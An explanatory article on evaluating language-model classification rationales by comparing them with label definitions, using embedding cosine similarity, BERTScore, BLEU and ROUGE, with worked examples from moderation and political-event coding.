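# Comparing Model Explanations with Label Definitions: Embedding Similarity, BLEU and ROUGE

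## Labels, definitions and rationales

Definition similarity is a score for the explanations that language models give when they sort texts into categories. A model assigns a text a label, such as "threat" or "protest", and writes a *rationale*, a sentence or two on why the label fits. Most labels have a *label definition*, a written statement of what the category covers. To compute the score, an evaluator uses a trained encoder to turn the rationale and the definition into vectors (lists of numbers), then measures how close the vectors are in direction. Evaluators take a high value as a sign that the rationale fits the meaning of the category. BLEU and ROUGE, two older scores, compare texts by counting the words and word sequences they share.

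*Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024), like much earlier work, uses "rationale" to mean a snippet from the input, such as "great movie" in a favourable film review. The term now also covers the free-text explanations that language models write.

### Where the definitions come from

Content moderation is the most familiar setting. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explained that a traditional moderation classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy behind them. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take both a policy and a piece of content, and return a classification with their reasoning, so a platform can rewrite its policy without retraining the classifier. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) links the deprecation of Perspective API, a widely used tool for moderating online language,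 to the same move towards models that interpret written definitions. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), the main use of the explanations is to help human moderators judge faster and more consistently.

Moderation policies are long, but their label definitions can be very short. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 2026) counted 26,298 words in Meta's policy and 3,014 in the social network Bluesky's. Bluesky's label descriptions take up 242 of those words. Bluesky describes its "threat" label in one sentence: "Promotes violence or harm towards others, including threats, incitement, or advocacy of harm."

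Patent classification follows the same pattern with more technical categories. In the Cooperative Patent Classification, the code H04L covers digital communication and G06N covers artificial intelligence. Yoo, Zhang and Cao (2025), in *Self-Filtered Distillation with LLM-generated Trust Indicators for Reliable Patent Classification*, give the example of a model that assigns H04L to a patent and then justifies the code by the structure of an antenna. That justification fits a different class, whether or not H04L is the correct label.

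Social scientists write their definitions into codebooks, documents that tell coders how to turn texts into data. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, prepared three political-science codebooks for use with language models. The codebooks have 8, 12 and 142 classes, and each class has a definition, generally a single sentence, separate from any clarifications and examples. In one of their illustrations, a news report from Pakistan described schoolboys demonstrating for the release of a detained student. Rangers met them at a barricade, and scuffles and firing followed. Mistral-7B chose the label "violent political demonstration", with the rationale that the event involved "mobilization of crowds in response to a political event", a phrase taken from the codebook. The rationale also stated that both the crowd and the Rangers had initiated the violence, although the news report does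 not say who started it.

### Why compare a rationale with a definition

The more direct check is to compare the rationale with a *reference explanation*, an explanation of the same item, usually written by a person. Experts explained every answer option in the multiple-choice questions of *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, and its developers compared each explanation with the model's explanation of the same option. In drug safety, *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) similarly compared a model's reasoning with an expert's.

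Both *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) and *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describe collecting good human explanations as slow and resource-intensive. For example, one of Halterman and Keith's datasets contains about 30,000 short news reports on political violence, in twelve classes. Writing a reference explanation for every report would take 30,000 texts, while defining every class takes only twelve, which already exist because the human coders needed them.

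Label definitions also take work to produce. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) points out that codebooks require domain expertise, annotator training and reliability checks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that most published studies do not release their original coding instructions, so it developed its own codebooks, which it concedes may have lost important distinctions. Yoo and colleagues ask a language model for the definition of each patent class. The "definition" in a given comparison may therefore be the official wording, a reconstruction of it, or a model's description of the class, and a reader of the score would want to know which.

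A small invented example shows what changes when a definition takes the place of a reference explanation.

- Label: threat
- Definition: "A statement that expresses intent to cause physical harm to a specific person or group"
- Post: "If I see you at the station tomorrow, I will break your arm."
- Rationale A: "The writer warns that they will hurt the person they are addressing."
- Rationale B: "The post does not express intent to cause physical harm to a specific person or group."

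Rationale A is right and rationale B is wrong. (The post makes its threat conditional on a meeting, and the definition is silent on conditions, but a conditional intention to break someone's arm is still an intention to cause harm.)

A reference explanation for this post might read "The writer tells someone that they will break their arm if the two meet at the station." That explanation fits only this post, while the definition covers the whole category. The definition has to leave out the arm and the station because it must apply equally well to a letter that threatens an entire football team with a beating. If a rationale differs from a reference explanation of the same post, the difference is at least a hint that something has gone wrong. But a good rationale should differ somewhat from the definition, because it should include details of the post.

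The review *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an older measure called class similarity, from 2016 work on image classifiers that explain their decisions in words. It compares an explanation with the reference sentences for every image in the class, not just those for the image being explained. People wrote these sentences about real images, whereas definition similarity replaces them with the label's definition.

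### Four questions about a rationale

Somebody who wants to "check the rationales" may want any of four different things, and it is easy to run them together.

One question is whether the rationale is about the right category. The antenna explanation for a digital-communication patent fails this test. Rationales A and B both pass, since both are about whether someone intends to harm someone. Definition similarity is most directly relevant to this question, because a definition contains only information about the category.

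*Does the rationale apply the definition correctly to this item?* Rationale A does, but B does not. A rationale that is on topic but wrong can differ very little from a correct one. He et al. give the example of a hunger strike against abuses by security forces, under a scheme for coding political events. The code is THREATEN if the activist announces the strike, PROTEST if he carries it out, and YIELD if he ends it after negotiations. Sensible rationales for all three would mention the activist, the strike and the security forces, so only the verb would distinguish them.

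*Plausibility* is how convincing or correct a rationale seems to people, and the obvious way to measure it is to ask them. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), experts rated the justifications that a language model and three human annotators gave for their coding of five interview segments. The model's justifications averaged 3.80 and the humans' averaged 2.73. People do not always agree about plausibility. Two members of Majumdar and colleagues' team judged which of two models had cited better policy support in cases where the models disagreed, and the judges' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Plausibility also depends on what readers have in front of them, since B seems sensible to anyone who has not seen the post.

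*Faithfulness* is how accurately a rationale reports what led the model to its answer. A correct and convincing rationale can still be unfaithful. A model might label the post a threat because "break your arm" resembles thousands of threats in its training data, never use the definition, and then write rationale A. Some evidence suggests that the labels depend on more than the written definitions. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in their most detailed codebook, leaving every name and definition unchanged, 21.2% of the models' predictions changed on a set of 312 examples. Average accuracy hardly moved (0.619 before, 0.625 after), so checking the labels against the right answers would have missed the change. A rationale that cites only the definition of the chosen label would leave out any effect of the order. *BioEVAL* states that its similarity score does not measure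 the reasoning that produced the model's answer. Testing for faithfulness requires experiments on the model, and comparing two finished texts cannot replace them.

In the running example, reading the texts is enough to answer the questions about category and application, and a few readers could settle plausibility. But we cannot tell from rationale A whether it is faithful.

### When the definition is incomplete

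A comparison with a definition takes the definition as given. That is a stronger assumption than it looks. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, divide annotation errors into two kinds. An error of conceptualization comes from the codebook: the class definition is incomplete, so even a perfect annotator can assign a label that the analyst did not want. An error of operationalization comes from the annotator, human or model, who misapplies a definition that was good enough. (When Halterman and Keith (2026) published the paper in its final form, they renamed this second kind "scoring errors", because the literature on measurement uses "operationalization" in several conflicting senses.)

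In the main example, a political scientist wants to study peaceful protests, but the codebook does not mention violence, so a careful annotator labels a riot as a protest. Suppose a model applies the same label and gives the rationale that a large crowd had gathered in public to express its anger at the government. This rationale deserves a high score for matching the written definition, but the label is wrong for the study, which is only about peaceful protests.

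Codebooks define protest differently. The conflict database ACLED requires at least three participants who do not engage in violence, while the ACE scheme for extracting events from text counts riots as demonstrations. Halterman and Keith give the example of a sentence about angry youths smashing the windows of businesses, whose correct label depends on the codebook used. The codebooks are built for different purposes, and neither is more accurate. The distance between a rationale for that sentence and the definition of protest therefore depends on which codebook supplies the definition.

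A more accurate model does not correct the bias caused by an incomplete codebook. Halterman and Keith simulated a study in which peaceful protests raised an outcome by 1 and violent events lowered it by 5, then estimated the effect of protest from simulated labels with a standard statistical correction. The estimates centred on the true value with a complete codebook, but stayed biased with one that failed to exclude violence, even as the simulated model's error rate fell to zero. Halterman and Keith do not discuss similarity scores, but their argument seems to apply to them too. If a label's definition is wrong, a better encoder would only measure more precisely how similar a rationale is to that definition.

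Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, found defects of this sort in a published codebook on political violence. Its definition of "assassination" requires deliberate targeting, but a clarification lets coders use the label whenever a body is found with bullet wounds or marks of torture. A rationale could therefore closely match the clarification even if nobody has shown that the killing was targeted. The entry for "other" mostly lists what the class excludes, so it probably contains little that a good rationale for an "other" item could resemble. When Tai and Li rewrote both entries, the model's F1 score for "other", which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.429 to 0.535 on new documents.

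Some of what coders know is never written down. Tai and Li cite a codebook on how politicians claim credit for the results of European summits. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. Independent coders who worked from the released text reached about 0.43. A rationale that followed the original team's unwritten conventions might be right and still match the released definition poorly.

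The two-way division needs a right answer to measure errors against, and Halterman and Keith limit it to tasks where a complete codebook fixes one correct label for each document. In moderation, the right answer is often less clear. When one model called a Bluesky post "rude" and another called it safe, the two judges in Majumdar and colleagues' study agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time.

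The threat example is simple enough for the division to work. Rationale B is an error of operationalization, because the definition settles the case and B misapplies it. The post "I will set fire to your car tonight" is a different case. The example definition covers physical harm to people, so read literally it excludes this post, though many platforms would want it labelled a threat. If a model labels it a threat and explains that the writer intends to destroy the reader's car, the rationale serves the platform's purpose even though it departs from the written definition. Comparing rationales with the definition can at best catch mistakes like B's, and cannot show that the definition should have mentioned cars.

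## How an embedding similarity score is computed

To measure definition similarity, a neural network encoder converts the rationale and the label definition separately into vectors. The evaluator then compares the two vectors.

### From two texts to one number

A tokenizer first splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder then assigns every token a vector. Its layers pass information between the tokens, so "break" gets a different vector in "break your arm" than in "break for lunch".

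A text of fifteen tokens now has fifteen vectors, and pooling reduces them to one. Mean pooling averages them. Other methods keep only the first or last token's vector, or use attention pooling, a weighted average with learned weights. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) compares all four methods for a small Google encoder. Mean pooling did best overall by a small margin. On sentence-similarity tasks it scored 74.5, and the others scored between 73.8 and 74.1. Alibaba's encoders, described in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), use the last token's vector instead. In those models information flows only from left to right, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text.

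The last step is to divide each pooled vector by its length and take the dot product. This gives the cosine similarity. For a rationale vector $r$ and a definition vector $d$,

$$\cos(r,d)=\frac{r\cdot d}{\|r\|\,\|d\|}=\frac{\sum_i r_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling the length of either vector does not change the score.

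Here is a toy case, with made-up vectors of three numbers each. (Real encoders produce hundreds or thousands.)

- The rationale has three tokens, (6,0,0), (0,3,0) and (0,0,6), which average to (2,1,2).
- The definition has two tokens, (2,0,0) and (0,4,4), which average to (1,2,2).
- The dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8.
- Each pooled vector has length √9 = 3, so the cosine is 8/(3×3) = 8/9 = 0.889.

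*Computing Embeddings*, from the documentation of the widely used Sentence Transformers library, reports cosine similarities between real sentences, computed with a small encoder called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. "The weather is lovely today." and "It's so sunny outside!" score 0.666, although they share no words. "He drove to the stadium." scores 0.105 with the first sentence and 0.141 with the second.

Encoding texts separately takes much less computation than processing each pair together. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) considered finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. BERT, a language model from 2018, normally processes both sentences of a pair together, which would require about 50 million runs and 65 hours. Encoding each sentence once takes about five seconds. For Halterman and Keith's 30,000 news reports and twelve classes, an evaluator could compare every rationale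 with every definition after 30,012 encodings, whereas joint processing would take 360,000 runs. The disadvantage is that the encoder must compress the rationale into a vector without any information about the definition.

### Why paraphrases land close together

These steps don't guarantee that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Reimers and Gurevych tested this on seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When they averaged the token vectors of ordinary BERT, the rank correlation between cosines and human ratings was only 0.55. When they used the first token's vector, it was 0.29. Both did worse than GloVe (0.61), an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context.

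Sentence-BERT's remedy was to train BERT further on about a million sentence pairs, which people had labelled as entailment (the first sentence implies the second), contradiction or neutral. Two copies of BERT with identical weights turned the sentences into vectors $u$ and $v$, and a small classifier predicted the label from $u$, $v$ and the difference $|u-v|$. Training adjusted BERT's weights to reduce the classifier's errors. This raised the average correlation to 0.75, even though cosine similarity was used only after training.

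Most later encoders use contrastive training, which works on the cosine directly. The developers collect pairs of texts that belong together and process them in batches. For each text, the partners of the other texts in the batch serve as wrong answers. In simplified form, the loss for a text $q$ with partner $p^+$ is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,p^+)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(q,p_j)/\tau}}$$

where the $p_j$ are all the candidates, including the right one, and $\tau$ is a small constant that magnifies differences between cosines. The loss is low when $q$ is much closer to its own partner than to anything else. Over many batches, training moves partners together and other texts apart. Paraphrases end up close because many of the pairs are paraphrases, and because two wordings of a question tend to have the same answers as partners. Only the differences between cosines matter here. Adding 0.1 to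 all of them would leave the loss unchanged, so training does not tie a cosine of 0.7 to any particular degree of agreement.

What the score can mean therefore depends on which texts the developers paired. The training sets on Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* page include:

- questions and their answers
- search queries and web passages
- duplicate questions from the website Quora
- captions of the same photograph
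- long sentences and their shortened versions
- computer code and its description
- scientific papers linked by citation

EmbeddingGemma used billions of web-page titles paired with the text below them. Qwen3 Embedding used a language model to write about 150 million pairs for several tasks, including retrieval, translation, classification and sentence similarity. For a second stage of training, it kept about 12 million pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

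The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was trained on pairs of texts that belong together but can differ in meaning or detail, such as a question and its answer or a title and its article. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, point out that similarity scores mix several distinct relations, including similarity of meaning, relatedness, paraphrase and relevance. The relation between a rationale and a definition resembles several of these but is not identical to any of them. None of the encoder's listed training datasets pairs a rationale with the definition it correctly applies. A high cosine from this encoder is therefore evidence that two texts belong together in the same loose sense as its training pairs, which is much weaker than evidence that one applies the other.

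What an encoder learns also depends on the wrong answers it sees in training. In a random batch, a question about the weather may appear alongside passages about tax law and football, so the encoder can find the right passage by topic alone. Training for both EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3 Embedding therefore included "hard negatives", wrong answers that are difficult to tell from the right one. In He and colleagues' hunger-strike example, only the verb separates the three codes, so an encoder will probably separate the three rationales well only if its training included contrasts that fine.

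One of Reimers and Gurevych's experiments comes closer to comparing explanations. It used arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments counted as similar only if they made similar claims and gave similar reasons. The models were trained on two of the topics and tested on the third. Sentence-BERT's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.57 for a BERT model that processed both arguments together. Reimers and Gurevych attribute the gap to BERT's ability to compare the arguments word by word, whereas Sentence-BERT has to map each argument to a vector separately.

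### Instructions, queries and documents

Many current encoders add an instruction to the text before encoding it, and treat a search query differently from the documents it should find. Qwen3 Embedding puts the instruction before the query and leaves the document unchanged. EmbeddingGemma puts "task: search result | query:" before a query and a different string before a passage. In the Sentence Transformers library, encode_query() and encode_document() add the right prefix automatically. If an encoder has no prefixes, both functions do the same thing as the ordinary encode().

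An evaluator then has to decide whether to treat a rationale as a query. The usual convention depends on whether the two texts have interchangeable roles. For example, *ULME*, a 2026 paper on a combined embedding and language model, gives both texts the same instruction for sentence similarity, but uses separate instructions when a query and a document differ in nature. *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders* (2026) also gives both texts an instruction in symmetric tasks, but in retrieval it gives one only to the query.

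If the aim is to measure how close two meanings are, embedding the rationale and the definition the same way seems the better default, because the score then stays the same when the texts swap places. With separate prefixes, a swap changes both vectors and usually the cosine. Separate prefixes could also be reasonable, since a rationale and a definition are different sorts of text and finding the right definition among twelve resembles retrieval.

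Telling an encoder to "retrieve the definition whose conditions this rationale satisfies" may not make it do so. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tested about 50 instructions, one of them random typing, on eight encoders. On a set of science questions, the random typing was among the best instructions for one of the strongest encoders. They then added a paraphrase of each question to the pool of possible answers. Before this, the smallest Qwen3 encoder ranked the correct passage first for 72.4% of questions in SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Afterwards the figure was 1.4%, and the encoder mostly returned the reworded question despite the instruction to find an answer.

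Further training with such paraphrases as wrong answers raised the figure to 47.0%, and two of the eight encoders, in their best runs, already did well on a similar translation test. So encoders can be sensitive to instructions, but a given encoder may not be. By analogy, a rationale that restates the definition may well score higher than one that applies it to the post, whatever the instruction.

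The exact wording of a sensible instruction can also affect the results. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, ran six encoders on eleven datasets with about 40 reasonable instructions for each. The standard deviation of the benchmark scores was typically 2–6% of their mean, but reached 30–45% for some combinations of encoder and task. Any of the six encoders could rank first if it was given its best instructions and the others were given their worst. The study measured benchmark scores, not individual cosines, but an evaluator who tries several instructions and reports the most favorable similarity is also reporting a result that depends on the choice of instruction.

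### Choices that change the result

Each encoder has its own vector space, so cosines from different encoders are not comparable. An encoder's settings can also matter. For example, EmbeddingGemma lets users shorten its vectors from 768 numbers to 128. This lowers its score on multilingual sentence-similarity tasks only from 74.7 to 73.8, but it can still change the cosine between a particular rationale and definition, so a threshold chosen at one length may not suit the other.

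By default, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 processes only the first 256 tokens of a text. According to Sentence Transformers, 512 tokens is about 300–400 English words, so 256 would be roughly 150–200. Bluesky's one-sentence definition of a threat fits easily, but if someone used Meta's 26,298-word policy as the definition, less than 1% of it would affect the score. A more likely problem is that truncation would remove the exclusions from a long codebook entry that lists them at the end. A long rationale could lose its conclusion in the same way.

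Qwen3 Embedding accepts about 32,000 tokens, enough for almost any codebook entry, but a short part of a long text may have little effect on the text's embedding. With mean pooling, a 20-token definition inside a 200-token entry supplies only a tenth of the vectors in the average. Encoders trained on short texts may also represent long ones less well, according to Sentence Transformers.

The score depends on the wording of the definition, since two definitions of the same category have different vectors. Bluesky's definition of a threat, unlike the example definition, also covers incitement and advocacy of harm. Rationale A mentions only a warning to one person, so nothing in it corresponds to those extra terms. The evaluator also has to choose whether to embed the definition alone or with its clarifications and examples. Including an example about a threatening letter to a football team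 shifts the vector toward football.

A definition written by a language model, like those in Yoo and colleagues' patent study, may also share vocabulary and style with rationales from the same model, and score higher for that reason alone. A simple check is to write several paraphrases of each definition and see how much the scores change. If the best-matching label changes with the paraphrase, the result depends too much on wording.

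Some of the similarity between an explanation and a definition can come from both containing the label's name. Hase and Bansal (2021) note in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* that people's free-form explanations tend to reveal the label in tasks such as question answering. Language models often do this too, as in "This is a threat because...". If the definition begins with "Threat:", the explanation "This post is a threat" could score quite well without giving any reason.

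The evaluator can delete the label's name from both texts or replace it with a neutral phrase such as "this category". The effect on the score is hard to predict. In a fifteen-token rationale, a one-token name directly contributes one fifteenth of the average of the token vectors, but it also affects the vectors of the tokens around it. The practical solution is to compute the score both with and without the name.

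A post can be both rude and threatening, and the model may write one rationale for both labels. Suppose the toy rationale (2,1,2) is also compared with a second definition, (2,-2,1). Their cosine is 4/9, or 0.444, so the average over the two labels is 0.667. If the evaluator instead averages the definition vectors first, the resulting vector (1.5,0,1.5) has a cosine of 0.943 with the rationale. This is higher than the score for either definition alone because the second components of the definitions cancel out. Scoring each definition separately is safer, and having the model write a separate rationale for each label is better still.

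An average over a whole dataset can similarly reflect mostly the common labels. In a made-up dataset, 900 rationales for a common label have an average score of 0.80, and 100 for a rare label have an average of 0.50. The mean over all rationales is 0.77, but the mean of the two label averages is 0.65.

### BERTScore: comparing token by token

Pooling discards information about which words in the two texts resemble each other. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues introduced *BERTScore* in 2019 to judge translations and image captions against a reference text. It skips pooling and compares the tokens directly. In one of their examples, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference.

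Here the definition serves as the reference. BERTScore takes the token vectors from the encoder and scales each one to length 1. Call the definition's vectors $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and the rationale's $b_1,\dots,b_n$. For each token, BERTScore then finds the most similar token in the other text:

$$R=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j}\,(a_i\cdot b_j),\qquad P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\,(a_i\cdot b_j),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

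Recall, $R$, is the average, over the definition's tokens, of each token's highest similarity to any token in the rationale. Precision, $P$, is the same average taken over the rationale's tokens, each compared with the definition's tokens. $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of $P$ and $R$.

The toy case shows how matching individual tokens differs from comparing whole texts. The rationale's token (6,0,0) matches the definition's (2,0,0) with a cosine of 1. The best match for each of its other two tokens, (0,3,0) and (0,0,6), is (0,4,4), with a cosine of 0.707.

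- Precision is (1 + 0.707 + 0.707)/3 = 0.805.
- Recall is (1 + 0.707)/2 = 0.854.
- F1 is 0.828, while the cosine of the pooled vectors was 0.889.

BERTScore's matching is "greedy" because it pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token has already been matched, as happened here with (0,4,4). Pooling instead adds (0,3,0) and (0,0,6), and their sum points in a direction fairly close to (0,4,4). A whole-text vector can therefore match a phrase to a single word with the same overall meaning, whereas BERTScore must match the phrase's words one at a time.

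Recall is probably more useful than precision for comparing a rationale with a definition, because precision falls when the rationale mentions details of the post, as a good one should. However, high recall doesn't prove that the rationale covers every condition in the definition, since each token of the definition is matched to the closest token in the rationale even when none is a good match.

BERTScore can also give rare words more weight. The weight of a word piece is $-\log(m/M)$, where $M$ is the number of reference texts and $m$ the number that contain it. With twelve definitions as the references, a word piece in all twelve would get a weight of 0, and one in a single definition would get about 2.48. This usefully discounts stock phrases such as "an event in which", but twelve short texts are a thin basis for deciding which words are rare. With only one definition, every word in it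 would have a weight of 0. (The software adds a smoothing term, which changes these figures somewhat.)

The two methods also give different scores for the same texts. Herbold (2023), in *Semantic similarity prediction is better than other semantic similarity measures*, scored pairs of related sentences from a paraphrase dataset. With BERTScore, true paraphrases averaged 0.68 and the other pairs 0.53. With cosine similarity between all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings, the averages were 0.83 and 0.71. A score of 0.7 would be typical of a paraphrase with BERTScore, but of a non-paraphrase with cosine similarity.

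BERTScore has the advantage that an evaluator can list the matched tokens and see where the score came from. Opitz and colleagues advise some caution in reading this list, because each token's vector also contains information from the words around it. A strong match between "hurt" and "harm" may therefore partly reflect the rest of both sentences.

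## What BLEU and ROUGE measure when the reference is a definition

BLEU and ROUGE are overlap scores developed for translation and summaries. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) compares each machine translation with professional translations of the same sentence, as a less expensive alternative to human judges. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) compares automatic summaries with summaries that people wrote of the same documents. In both cases the two texts should have the same content. Most of the problems below arise because a rationale and a label definition should have different content.

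BLEU and ROUGE remain popular because they are easy to implement and quick to compute, as *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) notes. For instance, *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* reports both for its explanations, alongside BERTScore and a score from a language-model judge.

### BLEU

BLEU compares n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. "Cause physical harm" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams (bigrams) and one 3-gram. For each n, BLEU calculates precision, the share of the candidate text's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

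A candidate could get a high precision by repeating a common word, so BLEU clips the counts. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a candidate that consists of "the" seven times. The reference "The cat is on the mat" contains "the" twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7 and not 7/7. In symbols, for a single reference,

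$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{g}\min\left(\mathrm{count}_{\mathrm{cand}}(g),\ \mathrm{count}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g)\right)}{\sum_{g}\mathrm{count}_{\mathrm{cand}}(g)}$$

where the sums run over the distinct n-grams $g$ in the candidate. The usual version, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean of $p_1$ to $p_4$ and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

$$\mathrm{BLEU\text{-}4}=BP\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4},\qquad BP=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

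Here $c$ is the length of the candidate and $r$ the length of the reference. Without the penalty, the two-word candidate "of the" would score perfectly on 1-grams and 2-grams against any reference that contains the phrase.

A geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so a text that shares no 4-gram with the reference gets a BLEU-4 of zero, however many single words match. This hardly mattered for Papineni and colleagues because they added up the counts over a whole test corpus before calculating the precisions, and a corpus of reasonable size almost always contains a few matching 4-grams. They warned that scores on individual sentences will often differ from human judgments, but people who check rationales often want a score for each one.

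### ROUGE

ROUGE-N also counts shared n-grams, but it was originally a measure of recall. It divides by the number of n-grams in the reference:

$$\mathrm{ROUGE\text{-}N}=\frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the reference}}$$

Current software generally reports precision and F1 as well, and papers often give only the F1.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of $m$ words and a candidate of $n$ words,

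$$R=\frac{LCS}{m},\qquad P=\frac{LCS}{n},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\,LCS}{m+n}$$

(Lin's formula has an additional weight that can favour recall over precision. This version treats them equally.)

Lin illustrates the difference between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one bigram with it, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.5, because the first has three of the reference's four words in the same order and the second has only two.

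### Scoring the threat example

The 15-word definition of "threat" in the running example is "A statement that expresses intent to cause physical harm to a specific person or group". Rationale A, which is right, reads "The writer warns that they will hurt the person they are addressing." Rationale B, which is wrong, reads "The post does not express intent to cause physical harm to a specific person or group." The table shows both rationales' scores against the definition, with all text in lower case and without punctuation or stemming (reducing words to their stems, so that "expresses" and "express" match).

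| | Rationale A (right) | Rationale B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 2 of 12 | 11 of 16 |
| Matching bigrams | 0 of 11 | 10 of 15 |
| Matching 3-grams | 0 of 10 | 9 of 14 |
| Matching 4-grams | 0 of 9 | 8 of 13 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.78 | 1 |
| **BLEU-4** | **0** | **0.65** |
| ROUGE-1 precision | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| **ROUGE-1 F1** | **0.15** | **0.71** |
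| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

The wrong rationale scores much higher on every measure because it copies the last eleven words of the definition. Rationale A shares only "that" and "person" with the definition. It uses "hurt" for "cause physical harm" and "warns" for "expresses intent", and neither substitution raises its scores.

Pooling the counts, as Papineni and colleagues did, avoids the zero and gives A and B together a BLEU-4 of 0.37. The problem remains, though, because every match longer than one word comes from B.

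*Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (Kané, Kocyigit et al., 2019) points out that adding a few negation words to a text can reverse its meaning and leave its BLEU and ROUGE scores high. "The post expresses intent to cause physical harm to a specific person or group" gives the correct verdict in the same borrowed words as B and has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.83. B, which reverses the verdict, still scores 0.71. About half of that 0.12 difference comes from the change from "expresses" to "express", which has nothing to do with whether the verdict is right.

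That missing "s" also shows how much the settings matter. With stemming, B's ROUGE-1 rises from 0.71 to 0.77, while A's does not change. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for generating the text around scientific citations, found a similar effect on real data. Replacing one ROUGE package with another raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about 3 points out of 100, mainly because only one of them stemmed words by default. Removing stopwords (very common words) can also have an odd effect here, because many stopword lists include "not". Some BLEU packages can replace zero counts with small positive values, which would give rationale A a score slightly above zero.

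### Why a definition makes a poor reference

The choice of reference matters at least as much to this result as the choice of score. The reference explanation for the same post was "The writer tells someone that they will break their arm if the two meet at the station." Scored against that sentence, rationale A has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.41 and rationale B has 0.06, which is the correct order. The example is invented, and both A and the reference happen to begin with "The writer", so the size of the gap means little. The reason for the reversal still applies beyond this example. Two explanations of the same post tend to share some words for the event, whereas a definition contains only the category's vocabulary, which a rationale can copy whether or not it applies the category correctly.

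A specific rationale can even score higher against the wrong definition. Suppose the same scheme defines harassment as "Repeated messages that insult or demean a person". Rationale A also shares "that" and "person" with this definition, and because the definition is only 8 words long, the ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.20, compared with 0.15 for threat.

Definitions also tend to list alternatives. The example definition includes "person or group", and Bluesky's includes "threats, incitement, or advocacy of harm". A good rationale mentions only the alternative that applies, so it cannot have full recall. Papineni and colleagues found a similar problem in translation. If three references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the candidate with the best recall is "I always invariably perpetually do", which is a worse translation than any of them. That is why BLEU has a brevity penalty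 in place of recall. A definition puts all the alternatives in one reference, so ROUGE's recall is highest for a rationale that repeats the whole list.

A difference in length lowers the score whether the rationale is longer or shorter than the reference. If a 45-word rationale quotes a 15-word definition in full and adds 30 words about the post, its ROUGE-1 F1 is normally at most 0.5 (30/60), and more detail lowers it further. If the reference is a whole 200-word codebook entry, a 20-word rationale has a brevity penalty of $e^{1-10}$, or about 0.0001, so BLEU is practically zero even if the rationale consists entirely of phrases from the entry.

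The last difficulty is having only one reference. In translation, more references give a candidate more acceptable wordings to match. A human translator in Papineni and colleagues' study scored 0.35 against four references but 0.26 against two. Rationale B's 0.65 against a single reference is far above either figure, so an evaluator should suspect copying. Papineni and colleagues also found that a single reference per sentence was enough to rank five translation systems correctly, as long as the references did not all come from the same translator. Over a large corpus, different translators' preferences, such as "economy of East Asia" over "East Asian economy", then roughly cancel out.

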